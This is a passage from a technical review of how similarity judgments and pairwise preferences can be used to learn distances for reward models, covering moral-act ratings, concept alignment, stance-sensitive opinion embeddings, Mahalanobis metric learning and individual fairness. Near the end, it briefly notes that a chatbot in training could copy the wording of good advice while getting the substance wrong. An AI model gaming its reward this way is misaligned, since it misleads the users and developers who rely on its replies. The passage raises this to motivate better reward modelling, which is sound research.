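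Length is a weak baseline, and the descriptions' opening words are a better clue to which acts are bad. Of the 50 descriptions, 23 begin with "Demand" or "Refuse", and most of those describe something unreasonable. Raters who grouped acts by their opening words would have put many of the bad ones together without thinking about morality. A control based on wording would test whether they did. Political opinions pose the same difficulty, because two statements can share most of their words and take opposite sides.

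The researchers also gave the agent similarities computed from 20 language models. These correlated only loosely with people's similarity judgments, at 0.06 to 0.40. Agents whose similarities were closer to people's generally earned more reward. For morality, the correlation between closeness and reward was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on new acts. For difficulty, however, closeness gave no significant benefit on new acts. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person for shared similarity judgments to help.

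Their claim that human-like similarities make learning safer needs qualifying. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the agents with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices while learning. The researchers looked closer and found that the extra choices were acts rated just under 50, and that these agents chose far fewer acts with very low ratings. That is a reasonable defence, since a borderline act does less harm than a serious one, but the count of bad choices treats the two the same. The p-values also look too small. Correlations as low as 0.13 are reported as significant at p < .0001, which would take roughly 900 independent observations. The researchers must have counted repeated runs of the same 20 models as independent.

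Language models may be able to avoid immoral choices without similarity data when the acts are this familiar. The researchers let nine models, including GPT-4, choose acts directly after seeing earlier rewards, and most averaged less than one immoral choice. Closer agreement with human similarity judgments still correlated with higher reward, but only weakly (0.10). A fairer test of whether similarity data helps would use harder acts, on which capable models still make moral mistakes.

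Nobody has asked both a neutral and a moral version of the question about the same items. With these 50 acts, researchers could ask one group for the odd one out and another for the one that differs most *morally*, then measure how well the embedding from each group's answers predicts the ten ratings. If the neutral question did as well as the moral one, developers could use it without deciding which kind of difference to ask about.

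### Concepts before values

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also helped develop a more general argument for learning how people see the world before learning what they want. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) starts with a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the pedestrian knows what the lane is for might conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle, when the pedestrian actually has ordinary values but lacks the concept of a bike lane.

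In a longer example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant. A program that infers values from behaviour and assumes she knows every route will conclude that she prefers fast food, and it will become more certain as it sees her repeat the trip.

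The remedy is to infer the person's reward R and their understanding of the situation $\tilde{T}$ together from their behaviour ζ:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T})$$

Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much performance a program can lose by ignoring the difference between $\tilde{T}$ and the true situation T:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\, |R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

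Here γ sets how much future rewards count, and the last term is the largest gap between an action's actual outcome and the outcome the person expects. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the first factor grows from 90 to 9,900 times the largest reward, so a small misunderstanding can matter a great deal in long tasks. In a simulated maze with the same structure as Alice's walk, the standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. A hundred people who watched replays of the routes also took into account what the walker seemed to know.

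The same argument applies to pairwise preferences. Suppose people prefer the reply that sends the tenant to small claims court to the one that recommends posting the landlord's address. One reward model could learn from this that harassment is bad, and another that anything outside official channels is bad. Both fit the recorded preference, but a third reply that suggests asking a tenants' union for help would distinguish them. If people pick the address reply as the odd one out, they are grouping the union with the court, which supports the lesson about harassment.

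*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) extends the point to language. An adult and a young child may agree that juice should be shared fairly and still quarrel over it, if the child thinks a taller glass always holds more. Two speakers can also use a word the same way in every case so far and mean different things by it. On this view, training on human preferences acts on a model's behaviour, and we don't know whether it gives the model human-like concepts.

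In its strongest form, the argument is that no amount of preference data can teach a system people's values if it misinterprets the options they chose between. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that developers should collect similarity judgements first. The 2023 method learned concepts and rewards together from the same behaviour, without a separate earlier stage for concept alignment. A well-chosen pairwise preference, between the court and the union, could also have distinguished the two reward models. The 2024 paper warns that a model can match people's similarity judgements without using human-like concepts. Similarity judgements are one kind of evidence about concepts, and nobody has shown that they are the most efficient to collect.

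### Describing a moral sorting and obeying it

Even a perfect description of how people group moral cases would not establish whether anyone should follow it. For example, a community that gives no weight to animal suffering might group a decision about battery cages with decisions about kitchen equipment. A reward model built on an accurate description of that community's judgments would also give no weight to animal suffering.

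Verheyen and Peterson accept this, saying that they study the moral opinions people hold and that no recommendation follows from such facts alone. To apply the map to new cases, they add the premise that people's similarity judgements are reasonably accurate on average. The method depends entirely on this premise, but nothing in their data supports it, because agreement among students is not a test of accuracy. Shrader-Frechette had already raised this objection to Peterson's book, in which Peterson promised to determine what is right in each case but declined to say whether majority opinion is a good guide to moral truth.

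They also use the ratings to argue against theories with a single moral principle. People who followed one principle, they say, would rate all the cases that satisfy it as fully alike and everything else as maximally different, and the ratings weren't polarised in this way. But a utilitarian who compared cases by how much welfare was at stake would also give graded ratings. And even if everyone did sort cases by five principles, Mill or Kant could reply that everyone was mistaken.

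Preference data has the same problem. Any developer who trains on human answers gives them some authority and has to decide whose to use. The 2020 study drew on engineering students at one university, from a class that was 78% male, and Wynn and colleagues drew on English-speaking internet users in the United States. Moral ratings correlate at only 0.23 to 0.29 between individuals, so the choice of people matters, and averaging their answers can hide a minority whose sorting is better reasoned.

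Similarity judgements have one use that doesn't require assuming they are correct. Verheyen and Peterson propose checking whether people apply the same principle to cases they regard as alike. A developer could similarly search for pairs of replies that people call morally alike but a reward model scores far apart. Either the scores or the judgement of likeness must leave out something relevant, and a person can investigate which. People would have to be asked to compare the merit of the replies, because someone sorting by topic may group an honest answer with a lie, since both are about honesty.

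## Opinions and people: learning a distance that follows values

Written opinions are a hard test for any measure of similarity because a small edit can reverse an opinion while leaving most of its words in place. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) compare two texts with the opinion that something should be legal because "Religion has no place in politics if we truly want to be free." The first text has nearly the same words but changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The second calls for laws without religious influence, in quite different words. A standard text encoder gave the first a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original and the second only 0.82, so it rated the opposite opinion as closer to the original than a statement the original's author would probably endorse.

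Blair and colleagues call this a hard triplet. The original opinion is the anchor, the text with the same stance is the match, and the text with the same words is the distractor. They instructed the language model GPT-4o to write a match that kept the stance and a distractor that reversed it. These instructions fixed the correct answer in advance, without people judging which texts were alike.

The intended use was on online deliberation platforms such as Polis and Remesh, where people write short statements and vote on one another's. If distance in an embedding tracked agreement, a platform could use it to group people with similar views or predict how someone would vote on a statement they hadn't seen.

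### Separating stance from wording

Blair and colleagues assume that, on a given topic, some directions in the embedding carry stance and values, while the rest carry wording and style, which they call nuisance. For an anchor a, a match p and a distractor n, the difference between the two cosine similarities then splits into two parts:

$$\cos(a,p) - \cos(a,n) = \Delta_S + \Delta_T$$

Here $\Delta_S$ is the match's lead in the stance directions and $\Delta_T$ is its lead in the nuisance directions. In the example about religion, the total is −0.05, which could be a lead of 0.25 on stance and a deficit of 0.30 on wording. Cosine similarity counts both parts equally, so the distractor scores higher.

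This problem rarely shows up in ordinary data, because people who share a stance often share phrases too. When statements on Polis and Remesh were ranked by similarity to a person's own texts, people approved of the top fifth about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the bottom fifth. But this doesn't show whether the encoders picked up stance or only wording that correlates with it.

In hard triplets, the two parts favour different answers. Suppose training can multiply the nuisance part by a weight λ, so that the match's lead becomes $\Delta_S + \lambda \Delta_T$. Blair and colleagues prove that if the nuisance part favours the distractor on average among triplets with the same stance parts, then any λ with $0 \le \lambda < 1$ gives a lower average Bradley-Terry penalty than λ = 1. In the example, the penalty falls from 0.72 at λ = 1 to 0.58 at λ = 0.

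But the penalty keeps falling as λ drops below zero. At λ = −1 it would be 0.46, and the encoder would treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement, which is also wrong. Blair and colleagues therefore stopped training early, after 46 steps on 750 triplets. The theorem covers only hard triplets, so it doesn't guarantee better predictions for ordinary opinions, where wording is often a useful clue.

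A reward model for chatbot replies should account for wording when it matters to the user. The tenant who wants a deposit back, for example, may care whether the advice is friendly and easy to follow.

### Results on rewritten opinions and real votes

Language models wrote the training opinions on 2,000 political and social issues and then rewrote them as hard triplets. Blair and colleagues first tested the trained encoders on 875 hard triplets that GPT-4o had made from real participants' opinions. They then tested them on votes and ratings from 1,462 participants in 11 deliberation datasets, on subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. For each participant, they took a text the participant had written and two statements the participant had rated differently, and checked whether the encoder placed the higher-rated statement closer to the text. People supplied the labels in this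 second test, but they were expressing preferences rather than judging similarity.

The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Encoder | Real votes, before training | Real votes, after | Hard triplets, before training | Hard triplets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 68.6 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
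| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

Before training, two of the encoders chose the distractor more than 90% of the time. The gains on real votes are smaller than those on hard triplets, but they are better evidence. The same model and prompt produced the triplets for training and testing, so an encoder could have learned patterns in GPT-4o's rewriting. The trained sentence-T5-XL had the highest average accuracy in a comparison with 25 other encoders. It improved on eight of the 11 datasets and got worse on three. Accuracy rose for 52% of participants in the test data and fell for 31%.

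The trained encoder also better predicted how strongly people agreed with statements. In one survey on abortion, participants rated statements from 0 to 6, and the correlation between these ratings and cosine similarity rose from 0.44 to 0.61.

Both rewrites contributed to the gains. When the researchers kept the distractor but used a match with nearly the same words as the anchor, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 66.8% on real votes and from 79.9% to 78.9% on hard triplets. Wording the match differently from the anchor therefore seems to matter more for real opinions than for hard triplets.

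Another experiment suggests how mistakes might affect training if people answered the questions. Blair and colleagues swapped the match and the distractor in some of the training triplets, as if someone had judged by wording instead of stance. With 10% swapped, accuracy on hard triplets fell from 80.0% to 77.1%, and with 30% it fell to 64.1%. At 50% the benefit disappeared, and above 50% the encoder was worse than before training.

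If people are asked for the odd one out with no mention of stance, they might well pair the two texts that share most of their words. If most people did this, their answers would be harmful training data. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people the 875 hard triplets and asking half the participants which text is the odd one out and the other half which text takes a different side.

### Learning the distance from votes

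A developer can also use preferences to learn the distance, without asking likeness questions. This usually relies on the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs described in 1950. The model assumes that each person has an ideal point in the embedding, whether or not any actual item is there, and prefers items closer to it. For example, if one feature is reply length, a person's ideal might be 150 words, and they would like a reply less the further it is from that length in either direction. A weighted sum of features can't represent this unless someone adds a suitable feature, because it treats longer replies as always better or always worse.

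Ordinary distance counts every feature equally. A Mahalanobis distance uses a matrix of weights, M, to count some more than others:

$$d_M(x,u)^2 = (x-u)^{\top} M\,(x-u)$$

Here x is an item and u is the person's ideal point. The diagonal entries of M set how much each feature counts, and the other entries let features interact. If correctness has a weight of 4 and warmth a weight of 1, being one unit from the ideal on correctness is as bad as two units on warmth.

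Blair and colleagues tried this on the deliberation data. They left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used votes on each topic to learn a projection that reduces every text to 20 numbers. Distance in the reduced space is a Mahalanobis distance in the original one. They used each participant's own written opinion as the ideal point, so each pair of votes worked like an anchored triplet with that opinion as the reference.

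The projections predicted 77.6% of preferences on held-out votes, compared with 68.6% for the encoder trained on hard triplets. They also got 81.1% of hard triplets right without training on any. About 50 preference comparisons per topic were enough to overtake that encoder, so a few votes on the topic itself were more useful than many artificial similarity judgements about other topics. Accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 comparisons.

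Replacing the projection with a small neural network lowered accuracy to 73.5% on votes and 66.5% on hard triplets. This suggests that the original encoder already contained information about stance, and that cosine similarity used it poorly.

### When nobody knows the ideal point

Most preference data doesn't state what the person would ideally like, so the developer has to infer that ideal point as well as the distance. In *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, Xu and Davenport (2020) developed a method to infer both from one person's answers. They assume that the items' features are already known. One of their examples is a shopper who likes one material in a $50 shoe but a different one in a $200 shoe. Price and material interact for this shopper, which an ordinary distance can't represent.

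For two items $x_i$ and $x_j$, the difference in squared distance from the ideal is

$$x_i^{\top} M x_i - x_j^{\top} M x_j - 2u^{\top} M (x_i - x_j)$$

The person prefers $x_i$ if this expression is negative. The last term multiplies the unknowns $M$ and $u$ together, which makes them awkward to find. But if we treat $v = -2Mu$ as a single unknown, the expression becomes a weighted sum of the unknowns, and standard optimisation methods can fit it.

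Xu and Davenport prove that, once M is known, the preferences can determine the ideal point if and only if every direction in the space has some weight. If warmth had no weight, the preferences couldn't show how warm the person's ideal reply was, but warmth wouldn't affect which replies they preferred either. They also note that noise-free preferences can't fix the overall scale of M, because doubling every squared distance doesn't change any answer. They don't prove how many answers a developer needs, but in simulations with 100 items and up to ten features, errors fell rapidly as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500.

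They also used graduate admissions records from an engineering school. One dataset had 88 applicants whom the school had scored from 1 to 10. Using four features, such as test scores and grades, and less than a fifth of the possible comparisons, the method identified over 90% of the top 22 applicants.

A second dataset shows why nobody should take a learned ideal point literally. The method inferred that the ideal applicant had a grade average of 4.06, on a scale that ends at 4.0, and a verbal test score of about 158 out of 170, though the school surely didn't count higher verbal scores against applicants. Xu and Davenport explain that many rejected applicants had better test scores than some who won fellowships, because the school also considered factors that weren't in the data. A reward model with missing features could make the same kind of mistake.

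### Sharing one distance among many people

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) extended the method to many people in *One for All*. They assume that everyone uses the same M but has their own ideal point. For example, two people could agree that correctness counts four times as much as warmth, while one wants a warm reply and the other a brisk one.

The number of answers needed comes from counting unknowns. With d features, M has d(d+1)/2 separate entries, because it is symmetric, and each person's v has d. For K people, the average number of answers per person must be at least

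$$d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2K}$$

With 20 features, one person would have to give at least 230 answers. Ten people would have to give at least 41 each, and 100 people about 22 each. When many people share M, learning it takes few answers from each person, and most of their answers go toward locating their own ideal point. Canal and colleagues prove that carefully chosen comparisons can reach this minimum if there are also enough different items (231 with 20 features).

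These counts assume that people report exactly how much closer one item is to their ideal than the other, which nobody can do. For ordinary noisy choices between two items, Canal and colleagues prove that the excess prediction error shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + Kd}{m}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the total number of answers. The number of answers per person therefore grows as d + d²/K, much like the count for exact answers. If only r combinations of the features matter, the number per person can fall to the order of r, although the proof requires a very large number of people.

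Predicting choices well doesn't guarantee that M is right. Canal and colleagues prove that the estimates of M and the ideal points also approach the true values as answers accumulate, but only if the developer knows the formula that links distance to the chance of each answer. The error bound also contains a factor that depends on the items, and they don't show how this factor changes with the number of features, so a developer can't use the bound to decide how many answers to collect.

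They tested the method on real colour preferences. Forty-eight people had compared every pair of 37 colours twice, once in each order. The researchers described each colour by lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow, in a colour space designed so that colours the same distance apart look equally different. They compared a model that kept this perceptual distance with one that learned M from the preferences. The learned distance predicted preferences much better, and it depended mostly on lightness.

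This is the most direct evidence that a distance for likeness can be wrong for preference, even when the features are right. It also supports the two-step approach of SIRL, the robot method that learned features from similarity answers and rewards from preferences, because the perceptual features were still useful once preferences had set their weights. However, the perceptual distance came from a general colour standard, and the 48 people never judged likeness themselves.

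The results only partly supported the assumption that everyone shares one distance. The shared distance predicted slightly better than a separate distance for each person when there were fewer than 20 comparisons per person, but worse when there were many more. People may therefore weight the features differently, and sharing a distance is a compromise that helps when answers are scarce.

### Too few answers from each person

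*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that, in general, a developer learns nothing about M if each person gives d or fewer answers, even with infinitely many people and exact reports of how much they prefer one item. An encoder may describe each chatbot reply with 1,000 numbers, which makes d 1,000, and no user will answer that many questions. Asking a million users a few questions each doesn't, in general, solve this problem.

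An example with one feature shows why. Suppose two replies have warmth 0 and 2, warmth has weight m, and a person's ideal warmth is u. The reply at 2 is closer to the ideal than the reply at 0 by 4m(u − 1) in squared distance. If the person reports a difference of 4, the weight could be 1 and the ideal 2, or the weight could be 4 and the ideal 1.25. Every weight fits the report with a suitable ideal. Asking another person doesn't help, because their ideal is also unknown.

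A second answer from the same person does help. Suppose they also compare a reply at warmth 0 with one at warmth 4. The two replies are equally good if the weight is 1 and the ideal is 2, but the reply at 0 is far better if the weight is 4 and the ideal is 1.25. In general, each person has to answer more than d questions before their answers can be used to learn anything about the shared distance.

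The result has an exception when the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways. Each person can then answer questions within one group, and the developer can combine the groups afterwards. In a group with r dimensions, r + 1 exact answers per person can be enough. For example, if replies in one group differed only in warmth and replies in another only in length, two answers per person might be enough. But the developer would also need groups in which features changed together to learn how they interact.

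The method can require many groups, at least 55 if the groups are one-dimensional and there are ten features. Wang and colleagues tested it by simulation with 80 such groups and noisy choices between two items. It recovered M reasonably well even from two answers per person, and better with more. They did not test it on real people, and the developer would have to find or write the groups of replies.

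The success of 50 comparisons per topic in the deliberation data is consistent with the impossibility result. Participants had written down their opinions, so Blair and colleagues didn't have to infer anyone's ideal point. They also learned only 20 dimensions and measured how well the projection predicted votes, without trying to recover a true M. For a chatbot, asking users to write or choose one reply they would be happy with could greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed.

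### Which people should count as alike

Sometimes likeness itself is what a developer needs to know. Under a principle called individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. If f is the algorithm, d the distance between two people and D the difference between their outcomes, the rule is

$$D\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big) \le \ell\, d(x_i, x_j)$$

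where ℓ limits how quickly outcomes can change with distance. The difficulty is to find d, since two patients can be alike in age and income but need quite different treatment.

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning the distance d by asking experts anchored triplet questions. A radiologist might see three chest X-rays and say whether the first is more like the second or the third in its evidence for pneumonia. The question specifies what to compare, so it avoids the main objection to asking how morally similar two cases are.

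They assume that d is a Mahalanobis distance that depends on only a few combinations of features. The probability of each answer follows the logistic rule that RAPL used for robot videos, applied here to squared distances.

Their method first roughly estimates all the distances and finds a matrix M that fits them. It then adjusts M step by step to make the recorded answers more probable. Without the rough estimate, the adjustment could start in a region where it isn't guaranteed to reach the right matrix.

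Under their assumptions about the data, the error in M after T steps is at most a constant times

$$e^{-T} + \frac{1}{n}$$

where n is the number of people being compared. The first part soon becomes negligible, so doubling the number of people roughly halves the bound.

The guarantee assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible triplets, so doubling the number of people requires about eight times as many answers. The experiments with artificial data used 120 people with 20 features each and included each possible triplet with a probability of one half, which comes to about 840,000 answers. At three seconds each, as in the study of object photographs, they would take about 700 hours, and X-rays take longer to compare than such photographs. The d n log n bound suggests that far fewer answers could be enough to predict new ones, but the proof by Olson and colleagues doesn't cover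 such small samples.

The researchers simulated all the answers in these experiments. For each dataset, they generated a random distance, used it to compute the answers, and tried to recover it from them. They used artificial features as well as real records about employment, credit card defaults and diabetes. The estimates quickly approached the true distance in every case.

Olson and colleagues then trained classifiers to be fair according to the estimated distance and checked whether they were also fair according to the true one. Their measure compares a classifier's error on a person with its error on a similar person chosen to make it do badly. A value not much above 1 means the classifier is fair. In the five main tests, all values were between 0.996 and 1.007, and the results under the two distances differed by at most 0.6%. Comparing these results with those of a classifier trained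 on a deliberately wrong distance would show whether the measure can detect a bad distance.

The tests show that the method works if experts behave as the formula assumes, but not whether real experts agree about which patients are alike or whether their judgements are fair. Olson and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems for reading chest X-rays miss disease more often in patients from under-served groups. If radiologists overlook the same signs in the same patients, a distance learned from their answers could preserve the error and make it look like a fairness standard.

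Olson and colleagues also suggest using their method in reward modelling. A distance can't show which replies are better, but the fairness rule could limit how differently a reward model scores replies that people consider similar.

### What likeness answers can add

The impossibility result for preferences suggests one advantage of likeness questions. Wang and colleagues describe a preference as an anchored triplet whose reference, the person's ideal, is hidden. In an anchored likeness question, the reference is a known item, so new respondents add no unknowns. With 20 features, M has 210 unknown entries no matter how many people answer. By this count, 210 people could supply enough exact answers with one question each, whereas preferences would require at least 21 answers from each person who contributes.

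This doesn't reduce the total amount of work much. Even when the developer knows M, each person has to answer about 20 preference questions to locate their ideal point. For 100 people, likeness questions would save about two preference answers per person but require at least 210 likeness answers in total. This would be worthwhile only if likeness answers were easier to collect, or if a small group could give them on behalf of a much larger one.

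The method also requires people to use the same distance when they judge similarity as when they form preferences. In the colour study they apparently didn't, so a developer should at least check the distance against some preferences. It could help to tell people which aspect to compare. People asked whether two political statements take the same side are more likely to use the distance they use when voting than people asked whether the statements look alike.

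Blair and colleagues provide the best evidence on what likeness data add when preferences are already available. They learned the projections from votes again, this time starting from the encoder they had trained on hard triplets. Accuracy rose from 81.1% to 87.4% on hard triplets, but only from 77.6% to 78.0% on real votes. The likeness data therefore helped mainly where wording and stance conflicted.

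Such cases may be more common in reward modelling than in ordinary conversation. A chatbot in training tries many replies and keeps those that score well, so it could learn to use the wording of good advice while getting the substance wrong. If the preference data contains few examples of such replies, people's answers about which replies are alike in substance might help the reward model recognise them.

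A developer could also turn the same hard cases into preference questions. The person who wrote the opinion about religion and politics would presumably prefer the match to the distractor, and that one answer would train the encoder to make the same distinction. But preference questions about a view have to be answered by people who hold it, whereas anyone who understands the three texts can say which two take the same side, even if they disagree with that side. Likeness questions are therefore most promising for views whose holders are hard to recruit, provided that outsiders understand those views well enough to recognise them when they are worded differently.
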